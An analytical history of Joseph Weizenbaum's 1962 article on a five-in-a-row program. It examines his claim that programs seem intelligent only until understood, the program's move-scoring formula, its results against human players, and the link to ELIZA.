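# Joseph Weizenbaum's 1962 article "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent"

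## The article and its argument about why programs seem intelligent

*How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* (1962) is a short article by the programmer Joseph Weizenbaum about a program that plays five-in-a-row, a board game related to tic-tac-toe. The American trade magazine *Datamation* published it in February 1962 under the line "Five-in-a-Row offers no guarantees", on pages 24 to 26 (some bibliographies incorrectly give 22 to 24). Most of the article explains, with formulas, how the program picks a move. In two paragraphs before this explanation, Weizenbaum argues that a program seems intelligent to people as long as they do not understand it. He also proposes, more or less seriously, to grade the programmers who write such programs by how many people they fool and for how long.

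*Datamation* printed 41,125 copies of the issue containing the article, for people who bought, ran and programmed computers for a living. The neighbouring pieces covered industry standards, contracts for programming services and a new IBM machine, so readers probably did not expect philosophy. The article cites only two papers, both by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on machines that play games.

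Weizenbaum was a 39-year-old programmer at General Electric's Computer Laboratory in Mountain View, California. He had joined the company around 1956 to work on ERMA, a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America, and had designed its instruction set, the basic operations its hardware could carry out. In Lee, Weizenbaum and Cagle's *GE Computer Department Reunion* (1994), a transcript of a lunch conversation, he recalled that the laboratory lost its direction after finishing ERMA. Head office seemed to have forgotten the team, and with no assigned task, he decided to work on whatever interested him. The game article probably came out of this period. ELIZA, the conversation program that made him famous, followed four years later.

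### Who wrote the program, and what it plays

The article credits R. C. Shepardson, a colleague of Weizenbaum's at the laboratory, with writing the program, though it is often mistakenly called Weizenbaum's. Weizenbaum described the strategy and probably devised it, though he never quite says so in the article. In the 1994 reunion conversation, he said that he had written what was probably the first computer game program, and that it got so good that it was banned because games were taking up computer time. The printed credit is more trustworthy because he gave it at the time and against his own interest, and Shepardson signed with him when the two answered readers' requests for details in April 1962. The 1994 account is also wrong about the program being the first, since Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program playing checkers in the 1950s.

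Around 1960 people called this line of work heuristic programming, which meant writing programs that use rules of thumb to tackle problems for which nobody has a practical method that is sure to succeed. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field, Marvin Minsky wrote that a heuristic program should do well on a variety of problems but could be excused for failing on some. He added that "heuristic" is not the opposite of "foolproof", because a trick that speeds up a search may not make it any less reliable.

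Five-in-a-row, also called go-moku, is a natural subject for such methods. Two players take turns marking empty squares, traditionally on a 19-by-19 Go board, and the first to place five marks in an unbroken line across, down or diagonally wins. Tic-tac-toe is the same game with three marks on a 3-by-3 board. Programmers already had strategies with guaranteed results for tic-tac-toe and for Nim, in which players take objects from piles. For five-in-a-row, Weizenbaum knew of no way to guarantee a win, or even a tie, except by looking ahead through every possible continuation. That is impractical because players can place the first three marks alone in more than 46 million different orders and positions. The line about no guarantees under the article's title refers to this lack of a practical guaranteed strategy.

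### From "not understood" to "fooled"

Weizenbaum begins by declining to define intelligence. He writes that opinions on what it is form a continuum, and that most people in the field now agree that searching for a definition is sterile, at least for the time being. (He calls the object of such contemplation a "semantic navel".) Instead, he describes how people come to see an activity as intelligent, an observation he credits to talks by Minsky. When someone watches an activity produce results and cannot see how, it looks somehow intelligent to them. Once they begin to see how it works, they often feel a little fooled, and they now describe the same behaviour as "merely mechanical" or "algorithmic".

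This psychological claim is plausible, though Weizenbaum gives no data for it. He then goes further, arguing that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". But an observer's feeling of having been fooled does not show that the observer was fooled, or that the programmer intended it. Samuel is an awkward case for the argument because he was not trying to pass off his checkers program, one of the best-known game programs of the period, as a mind. According to Minsky, he was perhaps the only leading figure in heuristic programming to argue strongly against the idea of machines thinking.

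Having turned the programmer into a kind of conjuror, Weizenbaum supplies a way to score the act:

success = (share of the exposed observers who are fooled) × (time they take to catch on)

Suppose 100 people see a program, 60 of them think it is intelligent, and those 60 take 5 hours on average to see through it. The program's score is 0.6 × 5 = 3 hours, which is the average time spent fooled across all 100 people, counting zero for the 40 who were never fooled. A program that fools only 30 of the 100, but for 10 hours each, also scores 3.

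The score does not depend on how well the program plays. A program that loses every time but keeps people guessing scores higher than a strong one that they see through at once. The score does depend on the audience. If the same program is shown to 100 experienced programmers and 10 of them are fooled for half an hour, the score falls from 3 hours to 3 minutes. Publishing an explanation also lowers it. If 20 of the original 60 people read one after an hour, the total falls from 300 hours of bafflement to 220, and the score from 3 hours to 2.2. A programmer who wanted a high score would therefore never publish the method, though Weizenbaum does so over the next two pages.

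The formula is also incomplete, because Weizenbaum does not say how to count observers who never catch on. If even one of the hundred never does, the score keeps rising for as long as the timing continues. The best candidate for such an observer is the programmer. Weizenbaum recognizes this and jokes that programs so complex that their own author loses track of them "obviously have the highest IQ's". He says this can happen because the program learns and reaches a state that nobody wrote down, or simply because the author is bad at documentation and debugging. The joke works because a program can score equally well by developing beyond its author's understanding or by being badly written.

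Minsky takes the first of those cases seriously. Samuel had argued that a reliable computer does only what its instructions tell it to do. Minsky agrees, but replies that a programmer may not know what the instructions will lead to, just as a mathematician who writes down some axioms may not know all their consequences. If a system develops structures that its programmer neither anticipated nor recognises, the programmer cannot take all the credit. A programmer's loss of oversight may therefore be significant, depending on how it happened.

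### What Minsky and Turing made of the same observation

Weizenbaum cites Minsky's talks but none of his writing. Minsky had made this argument in print as early as 1958, in a paper for a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and he made it most fully in his 1961 survey. There he calls the question of what intelligence "really is" more a matter of aesthetics, or of dignity, than a technical one. The word seems to him to cover little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compares intelligence with depth in mathematics, where a theorem tends to look trivial to anyone who fully understands the proof, though they may still wonder how anybody found it. He writes that programmers who look for the clever part of a program find high-level routines that only pass work down to other routines and, at the bottom, loops of trivial operations.

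All of this could appear in Weizenbaum's opening, but Minsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He says that being unable to point to the intelligence in a program does not show that computers cannot think, because we may be unable to point to it in people either. If we understood the structure of a human mind, it too might seem less mysterious, and we might think less highly of ourselves. Weizenbaum's article omits this part of Minsky's argument. It stops at the observer's disappointment and builds its own argument on that.

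Weizenbaum also omits respect from Minsky's formula, which combines it with lack of understanding (though Minsky may have put it that way in the talks). Without respect, the premise is too broad. A program that placed its marks on the board at random would baffle everyone who watched it, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

Alan Turing had made this point in *Intelligent Machinery* (Turing, 1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. We are not tempted to see intelligence if we can explain and predict the behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. One person may therefore find an object intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does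 not. Turing tied the remark to an experiment that he had tried in a rougher form. A weak chess player faces either another weak player or a person mechanically following written rules of play, with the moves passed between two rooms, and may find it hard to tell which. The report was first published in 1968, so Weizenbaum and Minsky very likely did not know it. People seem to have reached the idea independently once they had a machine, or rules for one, to try on somebody.

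Turing's wording is also more careful because he asks that we be able to explain *and* predict a machine's behavior. Weizenbaum could explain the program's moves, since he knew the rule behind them, but he had never predicted them well enough to beat it.

The second verdict, "merely mechanical", shows that the first was a mistake only if we assume that nothing is intelligent if a person can follow how it works. Weizenbaum neither states nor defends that premise in his opening, and Minsky's remark about people points to an unwelcome consequence of it. If neuroscientists one day traced a chess master's choice of move from one cell to the next, we would have to say that the master had never been intelligent. Turing expected people to react in just this way. In a 1952 radio discussion that Proudfoot (2020) quotes in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, he said that as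 soon as one sees cause and effect at work in the brain, one stops regarding it as thinking and takes it for "unimaginative donkey-work". Somebody might still accept the premise on independent grounds, but the observer's feeling of having been fooled does not support it, because that feeling would be the same whether the observer was correcting an error or making one.

It is also possible that neither verdict is an error. Proudfoot argues that Turing took intelligence to be a response-dependent concept, like colour. On a simple theory of that kind, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. A physicist who explains how an apple's skin reflects light has not shown that the apple was never red, and by the same logic, explaining how a program works would not show that it was never intelligent. Such a theory has to specify the normal observers and the normal conditions.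 On Proudfoot's reading, Turing did this by choosing an average interrogator who is not an expert on machines and may ask about almost anything. Weizenbaum's observer is whoever happens to be watching a board game. Counting such observers' reactions is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't show whether the program is intelligent. Even a high score would be poor evidence of intelligence because, as Proudfoot points out, a fooled judge may just be gullible, or the programmer lucky.

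*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Weizenbaum's change of subject did lasting harm, and stresses the word "Appear" in his title. Turing had asked whether a machine could learn enough to pass for human, a project he expected to take fifty years. On this account, Weizenbaum asked instead how easily computers mislead people, and later readers projected his question back onto Turing's test. Weizenbaum did change the question, but the charge is too strong against the 1962 article, which never mentions Turing or his test. Nor does the article ignore learning. Besides the joke about IQs, Weizenbaum reports that the program was serving as a practice opponent for programs meant to learn the game. The complaint fits ELIZA better. Gonçalves's term for the observer's change of mind, the "AI effect", is more useful here. It refers to the habit of thinking that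 a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and deciding that it does not once a machine succeeds. On this view, Weizenbaum's observer, who ends up saying "merely mechanical", has perhaps swapped one bias for another. Weizenbaum has no word for the second bias, and his formula treats an observer who gives in to it as having caught on.

Weizenbaum's formula is not a serious proposal for measurement, and he never works out a score for his own program. The article contains obvious jokes, and the magazine had room for humour written as instructions. Four pages after the article ends, the same issue of *Datamation* has Jackson Granholm's "How to Design a Kludge", a mock manual for building terrible computers. In *GE Computer Department Reunion*, Weizenbaum cheerfully called himself a con man when discussing a trick program he used to mystify his neighbours.

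In the next paragraph, Weizenbaum applies his joking criterion to the program and says that, by this measure, it certainly makes the computer seem intelligent to many observers. For a while the program builds its own lines and lets the opponent build too, and it turns openly defensive only now and then, which he says gives "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He had evidently watched this way of playing fool people. In his next sentence he writes that the program is a simple algorithm, and that he will show it.

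## How the program chooses its moves

The program gives each empty square two scores, one for its worth to the human player and one for its worth to the machine. It combines them into a single number and marks the square with the largest number. It uses only the marks already on the board and does not look ahead to possible replies.

### Scoring a square

The program builds its scores from chains, which are any five consecutive squares in a row, column or diagonal. A player wins by filling a chain, and a 19-by-19 board has 1,020 of them. Weizenbaum calls a chain interesting to one side as long as the other side has no mark in it. A single opposing mark makes the chain permanently uninteresting to that side, because marks are never removed.

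A square well away from the edges lies in 20 chains, five in each of the four directions. Together these chains cover 32 other squares, four on either side in each direction. This keeps the bookkeeping small. When somebody marks a square, only the scores of the 32 squares linked to it can change, so the program recomputes those and leaves the rest alone. (Squares near an edge lie in fewer chains, down to three in a corner, but Weizenbaum's definitions ignore edges.)

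The program then weights each interesting chain by the number of marks the side already has in it. A chain with one mark has a weight of 5, two marks 25, three marks 80 and four marks 1000, while an empty chain has a weight of 0. The position value of an empty square is the sum of the weights of that side's interesting chains through it. Weizenbaum writes PPV for the value to the player and MPV for the value to the machine.

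When one side has two adjacent marks in a row with empty space all around (an "open two"), the square at either end of the pair lies on five chains along that row. Three of these chains contain both marks, one contains only the nearer mark, and one contains neither, so the square is worth 3 × 25 + 5 = 80 to that side. The table gives values calculated the same way for some other common squares. These figures and the worked positions below use Weizenbaum's weights but are not from the article.

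| Empty square | Sum of weights | Position value |
|---|---|---|
| Next to a single mark | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| End of an open two | 3 × 25 + 5 | 80 |
| End of a three that is blocked at the other end | 80 + 25 + 5 | 110 |
| Crossing point of two open twos | 2 × 80 | 160 |
| End of an open three | 2 × 80 + 25 + 5 | 190 |

The program has no rule for open or blocked lines. An open three scores higher than a blocked one only because more of the chains through its end can still be completed.

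### From two scores to one move

To choose a move, the program takes every empty square that is linked to a marked one and computes

N = K1 × PPV + R × K2 × MPV

K1 and K2 are small whole numbers that the programmer sets in advance. R, which changes from move to move, is the highest MPV on the board divided by the highest PPV. Weizenbaum had noticed that people vary how aggressively they play by weighing the danger they feel against the strength of their own position. He uses R to approximate that judgement. The machine marks the square with the largest N, using a random number generator to break ties.

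In the following examples, K1 and K2 are both 1. If the player opens in the middle of the board, the machine has no marks yet, so every MPV is zero and N equals the PPV. The eight squares touching the player's mark score 20 each and all others score less, so the machine picks one of those eight at random.

Suppose the player has an open three and the machine has an open two, too far apart to affect each other. The highest PPV is 190 and the highest MPV is 80, so R is 0.42. The ends of the player's three score 190 and the ends of the machine's two score about 34, so the machine blocks. If the two sides swap positions, R rises to 2.375. The ends of the machine's three score about 451 and the ends of the player's two score 80, so the machine extends its own line.

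Comparing 190 with 80 directly, without R, would have produced the same moves in these cases. When the groups are separate and K1 equals K2, the machine attacks if its best square is worth more than the player's best and blocks if it is worth less, with or without R. R matters for squares that are useful to both sides. Suppose the player's best square is worth 80, and the machine can take either a square worth 120 to itself and nothing to the player, or one worth 75 to itself and 50 to the player. The second square scores higher by plain addition, 125 to 120, but with R at 1.5 the first scores higher, 180 to 162.5. A machine that is ahead therefore tends to choose its own strongest square over a compromise.

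The machine switches from building to blocking as soon as the player adds a mark that tips the comparison, and an opponent who does not know the rule may take this for a change of plan. This probably explains much of the "spontaneity" that impressed observers. The random tie-breaks also contribute, since the same opening can lead to different games.

Ties can also make the program play badly. If each side has an open three, the ends of both lines score 190, and the program chooses at random whether to attack or defend. Extending its own three would give it four in a row with both ends open, and the player could close only one of them. The program therefore passes up a certain win half the time. *gomoku.el* (Schnoebelen, 1988), a five-in-a-row game for the text editor Emacs, uses a very similar method but avoids this problem. It also adds up scores for every line of five through a square,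 without looking ahead, but it gives 15,000 to a line with three of its own marks and only 1,800 to a line with three of the opponent's. It therefore attacks when both sides have equal threes. Schnoebelen's comments on the method do not mention Weizenbaum, and the scheme is natural enough for two people to have thought of it independently.

Weizenbaum calls the ratio K1/K2 an "aggression coefficient", but as printed it is the wrong way round. K1 multiplies a square's value to the machine's opponent, so a larger K1 makes the machine block more. With K1 at 2 and K2 at 1, if both sides have equal open threes, the machine scores 380 for blocking and 190 for extending its own. Perhaps he meant K2/K1. The slip matters little in practice, since he found from experience that a ratio of about 1 worked best.

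He counts this ratio and the four weights as five free parameters. Only four are independent, because multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every N by ten and leaves the choice of move unchanged.

### Why the weights are 5, 25 and 80

Weizenbaum says that experiments showed the quality of play to depend strongly on the weights, though he gives no results. He justifies his table with two judgements about the game. One is that a chain of three should count for more than two crossing chains of two. In terms of the weights, the end of an open three is worth 2w(3) + w(2) + w(1), where w(3) is the weight of a chain with three marks, and so on. The crossing point of two open twos is worth twice 3w(2) + w(1), or 6w(2) + 2w(1). The first sum is larger if

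2w(3) > 5w(2) + w(1)

and this is the inequality that the article prints. His weights satisfy it by 160 to 130. If w(3) were 60, the inequality would fail, and the machine would prefer the crossing of two twos to the end of an open three.

The other judgement is that a chain of two should count for more than two crossing chains of one. An empty square next to two single marks, in different directions, is worth 8w(1), and the end of an open two is worth 3w(2) + w(1). The condition should therefore be 8w(1) < 3w(2) + w(1), and the table satisfies it by 40 to 80. The article, however, prints the right-hand side doubled:

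8w(1) < 2[3w(2) + w(1)]

This simplifies to w(1) < w(2), which is too weak. Weights of 5 and 6 would satisfy it, but the end of an open two would then be worth only 23, compared with 40 for the crossing of two single marks. The doubled bracket equals the value of two crossing twos, so it may have been carried over by mistake from the other derivation. The error did not affect the program, because its actual weights also meet the stricter condition.

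Weizenbaum's weights also pass a test that Schnoebelen added later. The test requires the crossing of two open twos to score higher than the end of a three that the opponent has already blocked on one side. In Weizenbaum's notation, the condition is 6w(2) > w(3) + w(2), and his weights give 150 for the left side and 105 for the right.

Most of Weizenbaum's article is about the algorithm, and he took some trouble to tune it. He evidently cared whether the machine played well, even though his joking measure of success gives no credit for good play. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of his later conversation program, instead describes him as interested in the illusion of spontaneity and not in the algorithm itself, which he calls simple.

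### Faults and repairs

Weizenbaum acknowledges two weaknesses in the strategy, and no fixed value of the coefficient removes both. If the coefficient makes the machine too defensive, it follows the player's moves "like a puppy dog", and an observant player can lead it into traps. If it makes the machine too aggressive, the player can build combinations that the machine does not challenge until it is too late.

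A second fault appears when both sides have a chain of four, for example because the player made one instead of blocking the machine's. The machine should complete its own line and win, but it may block instead. Suppose its winning square is worth 1,110 to it, while the player's is worth 1,130 to the player because another of the player's marks stands nearby. R is then just below 1, so winning scores about 1,090, blocking scores 1,130, and the machine blocks. Weizenbaum's remedy is a separate "four test", in which the machine completes its own unblocked chain of four if it has one, and otherwise blocks the player's if there is one. With this test, the weight of 1000 no longer matters.

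The program also opens badly. At the start of a game the player has built nothing that seems to need a defence, so the machine heads straight for five in a row. Weizenbaum calls this "overly naive goal directed behavior" and says it gives the player an important advantage. The fault must show mainly when the machine moves first or after the opening exchange, since the formula's first reply to a player's opening mark is purely defensive. He suggests storing a few starting patterns of two or three moves each for the machine to develop, and adding "pattern detectors" to catch arrangements known to win if completed.

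A more basic problem is that the formula treats urgency as a quantity, so several less urgent advantages can outweigh an open three. An open three is urgent in a way that two or three weaker lines are not. As Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens explain in *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*, the defender must answer it at once, because otherwise it becomes a four with two open ends.

Suppose the player has an open three on one side of the board. On the other side, two of the machine's open twos cross at an empty square that is also the end of one of the player's open twos. The highest PPV is 190 and the highest MPV is 160, so R is 0.84. Each end of the player's three scores 190. The crossing scores 80 for its value to the player and about 135 for its value to the machine, or 215 in all. So the machine takes the crossing and gets two open threes, but the player extends the three to an open four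 and wins first.

Even a short look-ahead would catch this mistake. In April 1962, Weizenbaum and Shepardson listed look-ahead first among the changes they would make if they returned seriously to the program. They thought it would be easy to add if the program were written in a list language, a programming language designed for linked data. The program could then try a move, put the new position on a stack, try the replies to it, and clear the stack once it had chosen a move. They expected the hard part to be deciding which moves to follow, which to abandon and how deep to go, as is usual in heuristic programming. They had made none of these changes, nor any of those suggested in the article.

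### What later programs proved about the game

Thirty years later, the strongest programs worked much as the letter had proposed. Allis and his co-authors report that these programs normally used rules of thumb to pick the 10 to 15 most promising moves in each position and searched only those. Where threats limited the replies, they searched up to 16 moves ahead, counting both sides. Even so, the 1991 world champion program, Vertex, reached a provably lost position in a game where it had moved first.

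The first player in go-moku can always win, but Weizenbaum knew of no practical way to guarantee this. Some people already believed in a forced win. The International Computer Games Association, in *Go-moku family of games*, dates this belief to 1936 among Japanese players, who had an extended but partial analysis to support it. In the early 1990s, Allis and colleagues used a program called Victoria to prove that the first player wins on a 15-by-15 board without opening restrictions, both when a player needs exactly five in a row and when six or more also counts as a win.

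Victoria searches for a series of threats that ends in a double threat, which the opponent cannot stop. A four leaves the opponent only one useful reply, and a three leaves two or three, so each threat keeps the number of continuations small. To save time, the program lets the defender make all the direct replies to each threat at once. If the attack still succeeds, it would succeed whichever of those replies the defender chose. The program then checks whether the defender could break the attack with threats elsewhere.

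This search misses some wins, so Victoria combines it with a broader one. To prove a win for the first player, it needs only one good move in each position where that player is to move, and it considers just ten candidates. It has to account for every reply by the second player, but it can dismiss most of them together because they don't stop a winning series of threats it has already found.

The calculation took about 12 days of processor time for the first set of rules and 15 for the second, spread over several workstations outside office hours. The resulting proofs contain 138,790 and 153,284 positions. In the thesis chapter *Go-Moku*, Allis describes a separate checking program that found missing data and a programming error before accepting the final versions of both proofs. People had chosen several hundred of the first player's moves, many with the help of a Japanese analysis. The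 proof still holds because the program had to refute every reply.

Weizenbaum's board was larger, at 19 by 19. A first-player win is likely there too, but the calculation does not strictly prove it, because it covered only the smaller board and the extra squares also give the defender more room. According to the Japanese analysis that Allis used, a larger board increases the first player's advantage, and the ICGA overview gives the result for boards of 15 by 15 "(or larger)".

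A guaranteed strategy exists for the smaller board, and it was found without searching every continuation. But it is not a short rule like the one that wins at Nim. Victoria uses a simple score, similar to Weizenbaum's, to choose the first player's ten candidate moves. It gives 4 points for a three that leaves the opponent two replies, 2 for an open two, and so on. It gives none for a four, because the search for threats deals with those. Weizenbaum's program chooses its move by score alone, whereas Victoria goes on to examine the moves its score selects.

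## What happened when people played the program

Weizenbaum reports the games against people in a few sentences near the end of his *Datamation* article and says almost nothing about how they took place. Several readers asked for more detail, so he and Shepardson sent the magazine a reply, printed in April 1962 under the heading "gamesmanship".

### How a game went

The program ran on a Transac S-2000, an early transistor computer from Philco, at General Electric's Atomic Power Equipment Department in San Jose. A player typed the coordinates of a square on the console typewriter, and the machine typed back its own move within a few seconds. Nothing displayed the board, so players marked both sides' moves on a sheet of coordinate paper. Weizenbaum and Shepardson gave no figures for the program's length or running time. They explained that it was purely an experiment and that they had not tried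 to make it efficient.

With each move the typewriter also printed a diagnostic. It gave the machine's highest-valued and lowest-valued moves, the value of the move the machine had made, and the player's highest-valued available move with its value. The two men let these figures print in front of the player without explaining the format, though they could have sent them to tape to study later. A player who had worked out the format could have used the figures as advice on where to play.

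### Who won

The program played people "of various strengths", but Weizenbaum gives results only for novices and for himself. It generally beat novices, even when they moved first, though beginners probably cannot do much with that advantage. Weizenbaum himself never managed to beat it, a fact he calls perhaps ironic.

The novices eventually did better than he did. At first they tended to play like the program. Weizenbaum found from printouts of the games that in many positions a novice had picked exactly the square the program would have picked. After many games, the novice would suddenly start to play in an entirely different way, and from then on beat the program rather regularly.

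Weizenbaum attributes the early losses partly to the machine's "infallible bookkeeping". If both sides follow the same rule, the side that never makes a mistake has the advantage, and in a long game the amount of detail eventually confuses the person. Each new mark can change the scores of 32 squares for both sides, so after each side has made ten moves, the program may have recalculated as many as 1,280 scores. The person could also go wrong by marking the paper in the wrong place. Weizenbaum still held this view decades later. *If software is narrative*, a 2018 history of ELIZA's reception, reports an interview in which he told the historian Daniel Crevier that the program could beat anyone who played at the same naive level.

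Bookkeeping would also explain Weizenbaum's own record, since he knew the rule but could hardly carry it out in his head. But it may not explain all of the novices' losses. They matched the program in many positions but not all, and perhaps they lost in the others, for example by failing to see that an open three is urgent. Finding the move that decided each lost game would have helped check this, but Weizenbaum does not report trying.

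Oddly, people who had never seen the rule learned to beat the program, while the man who knew it best did not. He may have played too few games, or he may have kept looking at the board in the program's terms. Either way, understanding the program was not enough to beat it, and probably not necessary. Weizenbaum measures the program's success by how long it takes observers to "catch on", but he does not say whether a novice who starts to win has caught on.

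### Whether novices played by the same rule

A player who makes the same moves as the program may not be using the same method, because five-in-a-row often leaves only one or two sensible moves. If the machine has a four with one end open and the player has no four, the program's choice for the player is to block, and nearly anyone would do the same, whatever their method. A count of matching moves that left out such positions would be better evidence, but Weizenbaum gives no count. In other positions, counting only exact matches understates the similarity. When the machine opens in the middle of the board, eight squares tie as the program's best reply, so a novice who followed the rule perfectly would choose any given one only one time in eight.

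It is also unclear what the novices' moves were compared with. According to the article, the printout gave the move the program would have made in the player's position, but the letter describes it as the highest-valued move open to the player. These can differ. For example, if the player has an open two and the machine has an open three elsewhere, the player's most valuable square, counting only its value to the player, is at the end of the two, but the program in the player's place would block the three. Also, if the machine printed its suggestion before the player moved, the suggestion was already on the paper in the same coordinates the player had to type, and some players may have followed it without knowing what it was.

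Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about beginners in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They studied more than 1,000 people and 121 two-player games, nearly all new to the participants and all derived from the family that includes tic-tac-toe and go-moku. The study's model of a beginner, the "Intuitive Gamer", looks at most one step ahead. It scores each move by how much the move advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, then picks a move at random, favoring those with higher scores. This is close to Weizenbaum's scheme, which also judges the board one step later, by adding up the chains that a mark would enrich.

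The model's choices generally matched how people played a game for the first time. In a separate test, 238 people judged how a game was likely to turn out before playing it. The model explained 81% of the variance in their estimates of the first player's prospects, compared with 65% for a version that searched about five moves deep and 47% for one that played at random.

Weizenbaum seems to have been broadly right that beginners weigh their own lines against their opponent's and look little further. The new study does not support his much stronger claim that they used "the same algorithm". Many formulas of this kind would produce the same move in most positions, and the Intuitive Gamer does not use his weights or his ratio R. First games also cannot show whether people later change their style all at once, as he says his players did.

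### The moves that beat the program

Weizenbaum noticed that these new, "unorthodox" moves had low position values. In April he and Shepardson added that the moves that proved decisive for the player generally scored low. This makes sense because the program credits a square only for chains that already contain a mark, and a good move may prepare lines that have few or no marks yet.

Suppose the player has an open two, whose ends are worth 80 each to the player. Elsewhere there is an empty square two steps away from each of two single marks of the player's, in different directions. That square is worth only 30. If the player extends the open two, the machine will normally block the resulting three at once. If the player takes the quieter square instead, the board has three pairs to develop, and the machine can answer only one at a time. (The example uses Weizenbaum's weights but is not his.)

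Weizenbaum's remedy was to have the program check for low-valued moves. After such a move, it would play purely defensively and consider only the squares linked to that move.

Even if most decisive moves have low values, a low value doesn't show that a move is likely to be decisive, because blunders score low too. A novice's low-valued moves are probably not decisive. Suppose the machine has an open three and the player overlooks it, marking a square far away. The machine could now make an open four and win. Under the proposed rule it would answer the distant mark instead, giving the player another chance to block. The change might therefore have made the program worse against the people it used to beat. To tell an oversight from a plan, the program would need look-ahead to see where the move could lead.

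It also seemed to Weizenbaum and Shepardson that the algorithm was enough for the machine to win as long as the player made no unorthodox moves. That cannot be true of a player who follows the program's rule perfectly, because the program would in effect be playing itself, and the two sides cannot both win. It could be true of people who follow the rule but make slips, in which case the explanation is again the machine's better bookkeeping.

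### Why the play looked spontaneous

Weizenbaum attributes the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" to the program's occasional switches from building to blocking. Suppose the machine has a three with one end blocked, worth 110 at the open end, and the player has an open two far away, worth 80. The machine extends its own line instead of blocking the two. If the player had an open three there instead, worth 190, the machine would block it. One extra mark can therefore make a machine that seemed absorbed in its own plans appear to have been watching the player all along.

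People also leave pairs alone and block threes, so the program's play may have looked spontaneous partly because it was familiar. A human opponent who blocked a three would have been following the game, and the player naturally assumed the same of the machine. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* attributes such illusions to the ordinary way people make sense of everything they meet, not to an unusual lapse. A rule of blocking every pair would have been easier to guess, so Weizenbaum probably made the program's rule harder to detect when he tuned it to play better.

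Besides the random tie-breaks, the unexplained figures on the printout probably helped the program appear intelligent, although Weizenbaum does not say so. Players may have taken them as a sign of more deliberation than there was. A player who understood them would have seen that the machine was ranking squares by number.

### Playing well, playing like a novice and seeming intelligent

Weizenbaum calls the novices' matching moves a "sidelight on the apparent intelligence" of the strategy. But whether a program plays well, whether it plays like a beginner and whether people think it intelligent are separate questions, and his evidence is much better for some than for others.

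The program played modestly well, beating beginners but losing to people who had practised against it. It also played somewhat like a beginner, with the reservations above. It was far from mastering the game. *Gomoku* (2021), an analysis of the game and of a program called Wine, dates the first win by a program over a human professional to 2017.

The only evidence that the program seemed intelligent is Weizenbaum's statement that it did so "to many observers". He does not say how many people played, how many games they played or what share the machine won, and he does not define a novice. He also records nothing that a player said or believed, so nobody can apply his measure of success to the program. The printouts would not help, because they recorded the moves but not the players' opinions. The players presumably knew they were facing a computer, so he would also have had to specify what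 the fooled ones wrongly believed about it.

Even one player's remark would have helped, such as the one Turing made about playing chess against a machine of this sort. In his 1948 report, quoted by Gonçalves, he wrote that it gave a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive".

Resembling a person is also a poor guide to intelligence. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, points out that some human behaviour is unintelligent, and that doing complicated sums quickly and correctly is intelligent but not very human. Weizenbaum's program chose moves like a beginner, but it kept a record of the board that no beginner could keep.

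The program arguably only appeared competent. It did not plan or look ahead, it could not adjust when a player changed style, and at least some of its wins came from arithmetic. A person who never miscounted but kept falling for the same kind of trap would not seem to understand the game very well.

But competence at a game is mostly a matter of winning it. We would say that a beginner who usually beats other beginners can play. If novices really choose their moves by much the same rule, anyone who dismisses the program's choices as mechanical has to dismiss theirs too. Keeping track of the lines is also part of the skill, for people as much as for machines. The second argument is the better one as far as playing the game goes, so the program's competence was real but narrow. The illusion lay in taking a sudden block for a change of plan, since the program made no plans.

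By April 1962 Weizenbaum and Shepardson had let the program become dormant. They wrote that the computer's operators still occasionally amused themselves with the game "in lieu of reading Davis on computability", presumably a reference to the mathematician Martin Davis's 1958 textbook on what machines can and cannot compute. They did not mention the ban that Weizenbaum remembered in 1994.

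## From the game program to ELIZA and Weizenbaum's criticism of AI

By 1966 Weizenbaum had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and written ELIZA, a program that holds typed conversations. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) starts with a new version of his 1962 opening. He writes, "It is said that to explain is to explain away", and thinks this is truest of heuristic programming and artificial intelligence. A program may dazzle even an experienced observer, but its magic "crumbles away" once somebody explains it plainly enough. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios, "fit to be discussed only with people less enlightened than he". Weizenbaum wants his readers to reassess ELIZA in the same way, and says few programs ever needed it more.

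The observer in the 1962 article feels a little fooled, while the one in the 1966 ELIZA paper feels superior. In the later paper, Weizenbaum drops the charge that programmers set out to fool people, along with the formula for scoring them, and pokes some fun at the observer. "I could have written that" is a weak reason for demoting a program, since following an explanation is much easier than coming up with the method.

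### How ELIZA produces a reply

ELIZA works from a script, a replaceable list of keywords and rules. The best-known script, DOCTOR, makes it respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried by then contained about 50 keywords.

ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords and swaps pronouns as it goes. It takes the highest-ranked keyword, tries that keyword's patterns in order until one fits, and puts part of the sentence into a reply template. If the user types "You are very helpful", the swap produces "I are very helpful". The first pattern for "you" requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second requires only "I are", so it fits and isolates "very helpful". ELIZA inserts this into the template and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time this pattern fits, ELIZA uses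 the next template on the pattern's list, which delays repetition.

Early in the paper's sample conversation, the user says that her boyfriend made her come here. Twelve statements later, ELIZA asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, and she types "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. ELIZA stores some of the sentences that contain "my", and when it finds no keyword, as with "Bullies", it sometimes reuses the oldest of them after a stock phrase. The reply looks like a therapist's insight, but the reader supplies the connection between the bullies and the boyfriend. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, a follow-up published in August 1967, Weizenbaum points out that all the other replies in the conversation respond only to the statement just before them.

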